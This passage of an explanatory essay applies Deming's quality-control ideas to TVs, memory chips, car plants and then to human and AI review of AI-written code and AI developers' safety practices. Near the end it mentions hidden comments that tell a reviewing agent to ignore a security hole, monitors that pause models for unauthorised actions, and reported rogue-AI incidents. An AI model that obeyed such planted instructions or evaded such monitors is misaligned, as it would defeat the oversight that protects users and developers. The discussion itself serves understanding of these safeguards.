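Irwin Hersh, an executive at Emerson Quiet Kool, objected that American companies defined defects differently. He said Emerson counted paint dots and crooked labels, and had already cut its line defects from 70 per 100 units to around 50. His objection weakens the comparison but can't explain the whole gap. Even if nine out of ten American defects had been trivial, the median American maker would still have had more than six serious ones per 100 units. Cosmetic defects such as crooked labels also rarely lead to service calls.

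Garvin thought the Japanese advantage lay in "doing the little things right". Japanese plants reviewed their defect data daily, while the best American company did so ten times a month. Supervisors at most Japanese plants believed quality was the top priority, but most American supervisors said meeting the production schedule was. Detailed reports from repair people reached Japanese factories within a week to a month, whereas American reports were vague and took between a month and a year.

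Garvin also looked at testing and, by Flower's account, found that exhaustive testing did not guarantee higher quality, while the length of a factory's production runs and how it handled layoffs and seniority made a big difference. This is close to what Deming would have predicted, but it doesn't prove that testing is useless. A plant that makes many defects has the most reason to test, and under Deming's own rule it should. So heavy testing can accompany poor quality even if it helps.

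### Memory chips

Deming accepted that makers of integrated circuits have to sort their output, so chip factories are a good place to see what prevention adds when sorting is unavoidable. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, collected the evidence in *Manufacturing* (1983), a chapter of its study of the electronics industry.

The best-known figures came from Hewlett-Packard, which bought memory chips from Japanese and American makers. Each chip stored about 16,000 bits. Hewlett-Packard tested the chips when they arrived, recorded how often they failed in use, and counted failures after *burn-in*, which means running chips at high temperatures to expose the weak ones early. The first two rows of the table give the range across three suppliers from each country. The other two give averages for four Japanese suppliers and three American ones.

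| Hewlett-Packard's measure | Japanese chips | American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on arrival, end of 1979 | None | 0.11% to 0.19% |
| Failed in use, per 1,000 hours | 0.010% to 0.019% | 0.059% to 0.267% |
| Failed after burn-in, first half of 1980 | 0.25% | 0.97% |
| Failed after burn-in, second half of 1980 | 0.24% | 0.35% |

Even small failure rates in use mattered, because a computer needed many chips. In a computer with 128 chips running day and night, a chip would fail about once every six and a half years at the Japanese suppliers' average rate, and about once every eight months at the American suppliers' average rate.

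A Japanese trade association organised the March 1980 seminar in Washington where these figures first came out, and Hewlett-Packard had an interest in pressing its suppliers. Even so, OTA reported that the semiconductor industry generally accepted the results as valid.

Spokesmen for the American chip makers claimed that Japanese firms sorted their chips and sent the best ones to important customers such as Hewlett-Packard. If they were right, the Japanese advantage came from inspection rather than prevention. OTA thought this was implausible as a general policy, because the firms would have had to send the worse chips to other customers, possibly in Japan, and risk losing those customers. American makers themselves sorted chips and sent better lots to buyers who demanded them.

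Japanese chip makers relied heavily on testing, ageing and burn-in during production, so their results don't justify inspecting chips less. The results do support Deming's view that inspection should lead to changes in the process. One American buyer was surprised when a Japanese supplier sent a team of engineers to find out why 0.25 percent of a batch was defective.

Better chips allowed buyers to inspect less. An executive at the computer maker Data General said the company rejected about 0.03 percent of the chips in good Japanese lots and 0.3 percent in good American ones, and that Japanese memory chips were the only ones it didn't burn in. That fits Deming's all-or-none rule. Suppose a test costs 30 cents, as it did for his television manufacturer, and a bad chip that reaches a customer costs $500, OTA's typical figure. The break-even defect rate is then 0.06 percent, above the Japanese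 rate and below the American one. In practice, some bad chips would fail earlier, on a circuit board, where repairs cost about $5, so the break-even rate would be higher.

The Japanese lead was neither universal nor permanent. For an older type of chip that stored about 4,000 bits, buyers rejected 1.07 percent of the chips from the one Japanese supplier in OTA's data and an average of 0.53 percent from three American suppliers. American makers of the newer chips cut their failures after burn-in by nearly two thirds within half a year. OTA credited this partly to competition after the bad publicity, but it didn't separate the effects of better production and stricter sorting. American television makers, who were also catching up, had begun to burn in components, circuit boards and finished sets more thoroughly, so some of their improvement came from more inspection.

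### Car plants

By May 1990, researchers at the International Motor Vehicle Program, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had visited 90 car assembly plants in 16 countries, and 70 had answered their survey. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992) analysed 62 of these in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, leaving out the makers of luxury and specialty cars.

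The researchers measured productivity in hours of work per car. They adjusted for differences such as car size and number of options, because big cars with many options take more hours to build however well a plant is run. According to MacDuffie and Pil (2012), they also adjusted for absenteeism, and measured quality by counting only defects that an assembly plant can control.

MacDuffie and Krafcik divided plants into two types. A *mass production* plant protects its output with large stocks of parts, spare equipment and a big area where workers repair finished cars. A *lean* plant keeps all three to a minimum, so its production workers have to find problems on the line, a job that mass production plants leave largely to specialised inspectors.

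Lean plants needed far fewer hours per car and had far fewer defects. *The Industry of Industries in Transition*, the opening chapter of the book that made the programme famous, puts the human effort in a lean factory at half that of mass production. Later comparisons within the United States showed much smaller gaps. In 1993, Japanese-owned plants there averaged 18.2 hours per car and 56 defects per 100 cars, compared with 20 hours and 61 defects at plants belonging to General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, differences of about 9 and 8 percent. The figures don't contradict each other, because the book described the two types of factory as a whole and not every Japanese-owned plant matches the ideal. But "half" is not a safe estimate of what a particular plant would gain.

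MacDuffie and Krafcik also allowed for other factors, such as the size of a plant and the number of models it made, but none changed the main result. The most influential was the age of the car's design. They took this as a sign of how easy the car was to build, believing that newer designs needed less work and gave workers fewer chances to make mistakes.

### The same workers under new managers

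A survey can't rule out that lean plants simply have better workers. NUMMI, Toyota's joint plant with General Motors, is the strongest case for Toyota's methods because most of its workers came from the General Motors plant it replaced.

*The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports that the old plant's productivity and quality were among the worst in General Motors. When it closed in 1982, about a quarter of its workers were absent at any time and more than 700 of their formal complaints were unresolved. The joint venture reopened the site in 1984 with the same union, and 85 percent of its workers came from the old plant. Toyota ran the factory and designed its main car, the Chevrolet Nova, which General Motors sold.

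Within two years NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, and both consumers and General Motors' own auditors put the Nova in their highest category for quality. Absenteeism averaged 2.5 percent. A former Toyota employee writing for the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, says the plant went from General Motors' worst to its best in one year. *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing* says the plant made almost twice as many vehicles as before with the same labour force, for $750 less per vehicle.

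These results are hard to explain by Japanese culture or the lack of an American union. Early enthusiasm doesn't explain them either, since Adler found that the plant still ranked among the most productive in the world seven years after it started.

NUMMI is a less clean experiment than it seems. The 85 percent is a share of the people NUMMI hired, not of those General Motors had laid off, so some of the workers with the worst attendance may never have come back. Those who did had already seen the plant close once and had good reason to keep it open. They were also building a different car, the Nova, which was a renamed Toyota Corolla. If MacDuffie and Krafcik are right about design, some of NUMMI's advantage came from the car itself.

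The way people worked also changed. The old plant had 82 industrial engineers who defined how workers did their jobs. NUMMI had none, and teams of workers set their own methods, which everyone doing the job then had to follow to the second. Everyone Adler talked to agreed that they were working harder than before. Harder work can explain some of the saving in hours, but it is less obvious how it would make the cars better.

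Adler and Robert Cole later used NUMMI to argue against Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in Sweden. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, which includes a critical reply to them, repeats their figures of 21 hours per car at NUMMI and 40 at Uddevalla. Adler and Cole attributed the gap to how well each plant learned from its own work. But the plants made different cars, and comparing one plant of each kind can't show how much of the gap came from learning.

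### How much of this was due to less inspection?

None of these studies changed the amount of final inspection while keeping everything else the same. NUMMI changed its managers, car, training, methods and promises about jobs in the same few years. The car plant survey has many more cases, but its lean plants tend to combine small repair areas, well-trained workers and secure jobs. If plants that adopt one of these usually adopt the others, statistics can't reliably separate their effects. Garvin's finding about testing comes closest to isolating the effect of inspection, but it is hard to interpret because bad plants test more.

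Several of the other differences could have reduced defects regardless of what inspectors did. OTA reprints estimates by Joseph Juran, another American who taught quality control in Japan, of why colour televisions failed in customers' homes. He attributed 20 to 40 percent of failures to design, 40 to 65 percent to component quality and only 15 to 20 percent to final assembly. Japanese sets lasted longer in the 1970s partly because they ran at lower voltages, which put less strain on the parts. Matsushita, a Japanese electronics firm, gave new assembly workers a month of training, including a week on quality control, while a typical American worker got a few minutes from a foreman.

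MacDuffie and Krafcik would not expect a plant to gain just by cutting inspection. In their account, small stocks and a small repair area make problems urgent, but only trained and willing workers can solve them. A late delivery can stop an entire lean plant, so a mass production plant that cut only its stocks and repair area would stop more often. Deming also wanted plants to build in quality before cutting inspection.

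### Programmes adopted in part

In the 1980s, many American companies tried to build quality into their products, usually under the name *total quality management*. In *Partial Quality Management*, Kolesar (1995) wrote that control charts and quality circles (small groups of workers who meet to solve problems) "yielded little benefit" when companies tried them in isolation. He had consulted at about a dozen firms, and he and his students had looked closely at roughly 40. Almost every time, he found a wide gap between what managers announced and what happened on the shop floor.

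One of his examples is an aerospace company whose chief executive had set a target of 3.2 defects per million in everything it did. Its circuit boards were failing at a rate of nearly 150,000 per million, or 15 percent. Most of the logic chips on the boards came from an outside supplier and failed their tests, so inspectors in the assembly division routinely replaced them with better ones before testing. The division that made the boards kept using the bad chips because they were cheaper and the rework appeared in the other division's accounts.

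This is a good example of what Deming feared, because a downstream check let the people upstream keep making the same mistake. But the root cause was that each division was protecting its own budget. Even if the inspectors had stopped replacing chips, the board makers would still have paid nothing for the failures. The company could have changed their incentives by charging them for the rework, which is the remedy used in models of suppliers and buyers.

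At a forest products company, managers announced large job cuts four months after launching their quality programme. Kolesar describes workers who felt the company was asking them to help eliminate their own jobs. A year later, a newly trained quality engineer asked the chief executive what mattered most, and he replied, "Keep that tonnage up." At one of the company's mills, supervisors hid problems from their manager for as long as they could, although Deming's 14 points hung on the wall of their meeting room.

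If every failure is blamed on partial adoption, nothing could ever show that the approach is wrong. Kolesar's examples mostly avoid this problem because the faults were visible without looking at the results. In one health-care company, bonuses depended on production cost, and the aerospace divisions barely communicated with each other. The evidence would be even more convincing if somebody had rated the programmes before seeing how each company did.

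Kolesar didn't claim that his examples were a fair sample, and he wanted researchers to collect more. He thought American industry had improved considerably since 1980. Its cars were nearly as good as Japanese ones, and Xerox and Motorola had recovered from serious Japanese competition. He also cited early statistical studies that suggested quality management benefited companies. One of them covered companies that had won quality awards. Judges are likely to choose companies that are already doing well, so that study may overstate the benefit.

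### Toyota's recalls

Toyota had practised its methods for decades when it began recalling cars over sudden, unintended acceleration. Quality Digest's *Zenjidoka* (2011) counts more than 10 million Toyota and Lexus vehicles recalled since October 2009.

That number is a poor measure of the share of faulty cars, since a company recalls every car that might have a fault. But it does show how a well-run factory can spread a problem. If a worker forgets a bolt once in a thousand cars, 10 million cars include 10,000 with a missing bolt. If the fault is in the design, a plant that follows the design exactly will put it in every car. Neither the driller who gauges his own holes nor the worker who pulls the cord would notice, because both check the car against the design.

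The article proposes extending the worker's right to call for help to everyone in the company who hears from customers, including dealers and repair staff. One reader, Dirk van Putten, replied that he had tried this as a customer. He had bought five replacement mud flaps for his Toyota truck, at more than $100 each, and thought the design was at fault. Staff at his dealer agreed that it looked like a design problem but said they could do nothing. He wrote to the president of Toyota's American sales company and learned that somebody had logged his letter. One customer's experience can't show how Toyota usually treats complaints, and Rubinstein's account of its use of warranty claims was much more favorable. But Toyota depended on customers like him to report mud flaps that tear off on the road.

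## What happens when people are the last check on AI output?

The customer who complained about his mud flaps was, in effect, the last inspector of a Toyota truck. People who use AI systems often have the same job. A *language model* is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and computer code and then produces more of both. The company that develops the model is upstream, and the model's output is its product. Downstream, a user reads a chatbot's answer, an employee checks a draft before sending it to a client, or a programmer looks over some code. All of them are doing *human review*, which means checking an AI system's output before anyone uses it. If they miss a mistake, the next person to find it may be a customer.

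The comparison is strongest on Deming's point that sorting parts doesn't fix the drill. Correcting a line of code doesn't change the model, which may make the same mistake for another company that afternoon. The reviewer also usually works for a different firm from the people who could fix the model, so he is more like the buyer of metal rods than an inspector in the bracket plant. The comparison is weaker on what counts as a defect. An inspector can check a part with a gauge, but a reviewer often has to work out what the code should do because nobody has fully specified it.

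An employee asks the model for code and submits it to a reviewer. Like the driller, he can check his own work or leave that to someone else.

Researchers know most about code review, because software platforms such as GitHub record who approved what and when. A programmer proposes a change to a shared codebase by submitting a *pull request*. Others can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections or approve it, and then somebody *merges* it into the codebase. A *revert* is a later change that undoes an earlier one. *Coding agents*, programs that use a language model to write, run and correct code with little supervision, now write many pull requests.

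### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used the tools and when.

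To estimate how AI affected output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after he started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that touched the whole company at once, such as a holiday, but not of a change in a developer's habits that began in the same month as his AI use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by about 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. The unadjusted average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written.

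The review figures are company-wide shares over time, with no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the change AI caused. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
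| A silent approval (no written comment) | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. So people reviewed more code than before, but a much smaller share of the total. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Approving without comment doesn't prove inattention, since a careful reader of a good change may have nothing to add. But reviewers with twice the load had less time for each change, and they probably didn't read them all as closely as before.

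Deming expected inspection to become unreliable when inspectors shared responsibility. A more ordinary cause here is that output grew faster than the number of reviewers. Some reviewers may also have relied on the AI tool that had commented before them, but the records can't show whether they did.

The company cleared its backlog without reviewing faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same figure for all merged pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them bypassed careful human review. Late in the period, the company began letting AI tools approve some changes automatically.

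### Did the code get worse?

He and colleagues looked for signs that more bad code was getting through and found no sudden rise. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent, though this means little once the people who decide on merging have become more lenient. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (where a project's code is stored) than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The researchers attributed the extra bug fixes to these authors being busier, not to their having more to repair.

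Each of these measures could miss a decline in quality. Suppose the company reverts 2 percent of its pull requests, always three months after merging them, and doubles its output in those three months. Reverts would then make up only 1 percent of the new month's pull requests, although the same share go wrong. The count of follow-up fixes leaves out repairs by a colleague and doesn't show whether a fix was to the same code. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The developers may have been fixing old bugs or new ones. He and colleagues had no records of outages or customer complaints, and they say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

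More detailed measures from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, are less reassuring. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted coding agents, their code became 35 to 43 percent more complex, depending on whether they had used AI tools before. Warnings from programs that scan code for suspicious patterns rose by 18 to 19 percent, although the rise was statistically clear in only one of the two groups. These warnings don't necessarily point to defects that users would notice, but complex code is harder to change safely, and the resulting problems may not appear for years.

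The company's experience also doesn't isolate the effect of reducing human inspection, because AI review spread and the models improved at the same time. The flat revert rate could mean that human reviewers had never caught much, that AI reviewers caught as much as people had, or that the code contained fewer mistakes to begin with.

### Do reviewers look less carefully?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked changes in individual reviewers' habits, which company totals don't show. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth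 of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation: people who have approved many good changes stop looking hard. They argue that if reviewers had merely learned to trust agents more, they would have approved more often but commented as much. But most comments point out problems or ask questions, so an equally careful reviewer would write fewer of them about better code. The code may have improved, since all four of the agents analysed in detail received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. One way to test the two explanations would be to plant known faults in some pull requests and count how many each reviewer catches, early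 and late.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), another analysis of public projects, found a trend in the opposite direction. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed was over 50 percent in mid-2025. By early 2026 it had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, which held steady at about 14 percent. But in 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent inspector, but less if he counts as the author checking his own work. Agarwal and colleagues say such data can't settle which reading is right.

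### Do authors read the code they submit?

The worry that workers leave mistakes for the inspector applies here to people who submit AI-written code. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure how careful code authors were. The best direct evidence comes from reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them with very heavy review loads, then surveyed others in July and August 2026, emailing 28,130 people and using 2,590 responses.

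One interviewee said that authors "don't look at the code they're producing". When he asked them why they had done something a certain way, they said the AI had done it and they had left it. Another said that colleagues send out whatever the agent produced and expect "other people to be the checks and balances". A third had tried to coach an agent through the author using it, who only passed messages back and forth.

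The survey supports part of this. Roughly 240 to 320 people answered each question about how things had changed since AI-assisted coding began.

| What reviewers reported | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
| The reviewer found problems the author should have caught | 35% | 28% |
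| The same kinds of mistakes appeared in several changes | 24% | 32% |
| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The author did not respect the reviewer's time | 22% | 31% |

The third row shows no statistically reliable change. The last three rows show improvement, contrary to what the interviewees said. Newman and colleagues suggest that senior people with the heaviest loads may see more bad cases than a random sample would contain. An author who can't explain a change has probably not read it closely, and about a quarter of respondents met such authors at least half the time, but these are reviewers' reports about other people. Nobody in these studies recorded how long authors spent reading the code, or tested whether they would have read more of it if no one were going to review it.

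Reviewers were more consistent about their own difficulties. Among those who could compare, 56 percent found it harder than before to keep up with the volume, while 22 percent found it easier. When asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47 percent said more often than before and 19 percent said less often. More than half found reviewing more mentally draining. One interviewee said he used to review a colleague's code less rigorously if it usually worked, but now every change needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's.

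Most people who used AI review tools thought the tools improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but on average they found it slightly harder to keep up than non-users did. The tools may not have caused the difference, since people with the longest queues had the most reason to try them. More than half of respondents said that AI comments had missed some important problems at least half the time.

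### More code, but few more releases

If human review is the slow step, faster coding should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared changes in the two groups' output.

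They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who adopted all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

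Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, with zero meaning not at all. Consider a simplified version with one stage and the same elasticity, where the amount of code x and the amount of human work h both start at 1 and are equally important. Output is then ((x⁻³ + h⁻³)/2)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

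The result fits a bottleneck in review, but the researchers didn't observe review. The bottleneck could also be in deciding what to build, testing it or preparing a release, or each release may contain more than it used to. In four large app marketplaces, new apps got no more total use than earlier cohorts, even though there were more of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality.

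The company that He and colleagues describe relieved the bottleneck without hiring many more reviewers by no longer requiring a person to read everything.

### Should agents do the inspecting?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most agent-written code. He calls the usual arrangement, in which an agent writes and a person approves, "a dead end". Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, bases his argument on existing studies and presents no new data.

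He argues that agents can write hundreds of lines that look plausible and fit together but contain a subtle error in what the code does. Finding it may require running all the tests or tracing how data moves through the program, and a person reading the changed lines on a screen does neither. Careful review takes so much effort that he approves code because it looks right and the tests pass. The company then appears to have a check but doesn't get the protection. Each gain in coding speed also lengthens the review queue, which puts reviewers under more pressure to approve changes without checking them carefully.

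This account of inspectors resembles Deming's, but the evidence for it is thin. Monperrus supports the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code with a 2015 paper on reviews at Microsoft, from long before agents wrote pull requests. The figures on silent approvals from He et al. are better support, but they don't show what the reviewers missed.

Monperrus proposes that a separate agent review each change. People would step in when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky, and they would still approve new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. Deming's cost rule gives a similar division. Suppose a review takes $50 of a programmer's time, 2 percent of changes still contain a serious fault when the agents finish, and the programmer catches half of those. The review pays only if a fault that gets through costs more than $5,000. A mistake in the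 colour of a button won't cost that much, but one in the payment system easily could. Monperrus asserts that having people review routine changes already costs more than it saves, but he doesn't estimate these quantities.

Monperrus's plan replaces human inspectors with automatic ones but still leaves inspection at the end. That could be a large improvement, as it was for makers of integrated circuits, whose test equipment doesn't get tired. But a language model isn't calibrated the way that equipment is. He describes agent reviews as "deterministic", meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict, yet he accepts that an agent may silently approve a fault it doesn't recognise. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 55 percent of respondents had used or seen repeated passes, or several agents on one change, to make AI review more precise.

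Agents may also share blind spots. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook the faults that the writer tends to produce. Monperrus raises this objection himself, and suggests specialised models for security and several independent reviewers that must all agree. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose each of three agents catches 80 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, fewer than 1 percent of faults get past all three. But if 10 percent of faults are of a kind no current model recognises, and the agents' other misses are unrelated, about 10 percent get past all three, and adding more agents makes almost no difference.

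In that case a human reviewer is worth having even if he is worse than any of the agents, provided that he notices different things. If he catches three in ten of the faults that every agent misses, the share that gets through falls from 10 percent to about 7 percent. If he approves without reading, it stays at 10 percent. Keeping him is therefore worthwhile only if he has time to read, and the doubling of review loads took that time away. People are also better than agents at resisting instructions hidden in the code. An attacker can hide a comment that tells the reviewing agent to ignore a security hole, and Monperrus says nobody has fully solved this problem.

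Others want to keep human reviewers for accountability. Newman and colleagues report that the guidelines of Debian, which makes a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request. They contrast this with StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its agents forbid human review. Monperrus accepts that an automatic approval leaves nobody clearly answerable when a change does harm. He would keep human approval for high-risk code and deal with ethical questions when a company decides what to build and when it monitors the result. Requiring a person to approve every change does identify someone to hold responsible. But if that person approved forty changes that day without comment, blaming him for one of them punishes him for a workload his managers set.

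Reviewers also learn from reviewing. Monperrus says an agent can explain each change on demand, more fully than a busy colleague would. He concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and would need pair programming or mentoring to replace them. Newman and colleagues found some of this loss even with people still reviewing. In their study, 62 percent of respondents said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before. Respondents were evenly split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase. One interviewee was reluctant to let his review agent run by itself because he found out what was happening in the product by reviewing.

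Monperrus also argues that people add little to a system's overall design by reviewing pull requests, since older studies found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small faults. In the newer survey, however, about 71 percent of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and purpose, and 56 percent said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. These answers are self-reported, and some respondents may have moved to larger questions because they no longer had time for small ones.

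What reviewers learn can also improve the next batch of code. About a quarter of respondents used AI review tools whose instructions they or colleagues revised after human reviews. One interviewee credited these revisions with making the tool better. Shingo would have called this informative inspection, though it changes the instructions and not the model. Without such revisions, another interviewee said, he blocks a pull request and gets a very similar one a month later.

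## What would building quality in mean for AI developers?

A reviewer who keeps blocking the same pull request can't change the model that writes it, but the company that trains the model can. Deming addressed his advice to managers who controlled the process, so in AI much of it applies to developers. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an April 2026 post on Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission, accuses developers of repeating the mistake he warned about. It calls the main methods of AI safety "an inspection regime". These include *red-teaming* (attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails), *evaluations* (standard tests of a model's abilities and behaviour), filters that block bad answers, and training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

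The writer accepts that all of these are necessary but argues that they act too late, after the fault has formed inside the model. Developers also have a harder job than factory inspectors. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people within months, and developers' tests cover a tiny share of what those people will ask. An inspector can see a cracked weld, but even a model's developers mostly cannot read its internal state.

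The writer also has a stake in the post's recommendation, ATLAS, a technology from the writer's own team that is meant to keep a model's internal states stable during training and correct them while the model is answering. The post gives no results for ATLAS. Remy Wehrung, who replied on 30 April, agreed that tests of outputs detect failures without preventing them, but doubted that better design would replace such tests. He pointed out that mature high-stakes industries tend to combine safe design with monitoring and later oversight, and wrote that quality can't "be assumed from architecture alone".

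The word "inspection" fits some of these methods better than others. A filter works like the staff who sort brackets, since it removes a bad answer but doesn't change the model. Training on people's ratings is closer to gauging a hole and then adjusting the drill. Red-teaming can be used in either way. A developer who finds that a question produces a dangerous answer can block that question, or find out why the model answers it and change the training. Shingo would have called the second use informative inspection.

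### Specifications, tests and permissions

A coding agent works from whatever its user writes, as the driller works from a drawing. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about how they supervise AI-written code. One of them, the technical head of a small team, estimated that two thirds of the time now goes into refining the specification. He also said that reviewing the code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. He added that an experienced engineer would question a vague instruction, but a model turns weak input into weak output without flagging the problem.

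An engineering manager said his project accumulated AI-written changes for several months without enough people to review them, and the team eventually had to throw away a substantial feature and rebuild it. He thought the team might have noticed the problem earlier without AI, because there would have been less code.

A written specification steers an agent without forcing it to comply. It resembles a sign in a factory, which Dyer ranked as the weakest kind of poka-yoke. Several interviewees therefore enforced the rules that mattered through *linting*, in which a program scans code and rejects it if it breaks a rule. "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting," said one, who later became a co-author of the paper. The reviewer then no longer has to look for that mistake, and the agent gets the result immediately. Such practices were not yet common. In a survey of 50 computer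 science alumni in late 2025, 13 used files of standing instructions for their AI tools. The five interviewees described their own practices, and nobody measured whether these reduced defects.

A *type check* is a closer match to a poka-yoke device. It rejects code that supplies text where the program needs a number, much as a pin on the drill table blocks a blank loaded backwards. The agent still makes the error, but the program never runs with it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, recommends placing type checks, tests and security rules throughout the work, so that less depends on a single review at the end. He still reads code, but he chooses which parts to read and relies on the automatic checks alone where little is at stake.

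Narrow permissions go further, because nobody has to recognise the mistake. An agent that has no access to the customer database can't delete it, whatever code it writes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applies the same idea on a larger scale. It said in a November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that the responsible approach for now is to train its most advanced models with no live internet access. Like any barrier, this one depends on how well engineers build it, as an incident in September showed.

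Tests catch only what somebody thought to test, so their quality matters more than their number. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a literature survey, describes how Meta had a language model write tests for Instagram's code. Of these tests, 75 percent built correctly, 57 percent passed reliably and 25 percent ran code that the existing tests did not. Meta filtered out the useless ones and showed the rest to its engineers, who accepted 73 percent of them.

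Osmani suggests checking the tests themselves with *mutation testing*, in which a tool plants small errors in the code and runs the tests again. If it plants 200 errors and the tests catch 150, their catch rate for that sort of error is 75 percent. Most companies have no such estimate for their human reviewers.

GitHub now runs automatic security checks on pull requests from several companies' agents before the agents hand them over. According to Bhati, GitHub credits earlier checks of the same kind with preventing hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. That count is GitHub's own, and it doesn't include the problems the checks missed.

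### Systems that stop and ask

Sakichi Toyoda's loom freed the weaver from watching for broken threads. Some people who work with coding agents still keep that kind of watch. The technical head whom Stolze and Strässle interviewed described developers who observe an agent step by step and interrupt it early when it goes off course. His team also used other agents to detect when one had "completely drifted" from the plan, which would let a person supervise several at once.

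OpenAI built an automatic stop into GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), monitoring programs check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can pause a task. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the work continues. When another company's software uses the model directly, the task stops. A Toyota line stops in much the same way when an andon call goes unanswered.

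An unauthorised action is often harder to recognise than a snapped thread. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. When real problems are rare, most stops will be false alarms. Suppose that 10 tasks in 100,000 go wrong, and that a monitor stops 9 of those and 1 percent of the others. It would stop about 1,009 tasks, and more than 99 percent of the users it interrupted would find nothing wrong. Those users would probably start approving without looking, as Yu and colleagues suspected of people who review agents' code. Toyota could handle thousands of calls a day because a team leader was there to look into each one.

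### Changing the model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how one model's failures led the company to change the model itself. OpenAI had given some staff a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model failed in new ways that tests before this internal release had missed, so OpenAI paused access. The company then used those failures to build new tests and to improve the model's *alignment*, meaning how well it behaves as people intend.

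IT Brief New Zealand adds that OpenAI changed the training after finding that the model remembered instructions less reliably over long sessions. OpenAI also began monitoring whole sessions, because some problems are visible only across a series of actions. Toyota would call these changes countermeasures. A filter that blocked each bad action would not have made the model remember instructions more reliably.

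ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI now lets any employee flag a model's misbehaviour for investigation and ask the company to publish it, although technical staff decide whether to publish. People outside the company can't yet tell how it treats employees whose reports turn out to be wrong. At Toyota and Ford, that treatment strongly affected whether workers pulled the cord.

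### When does a review pay for itself?

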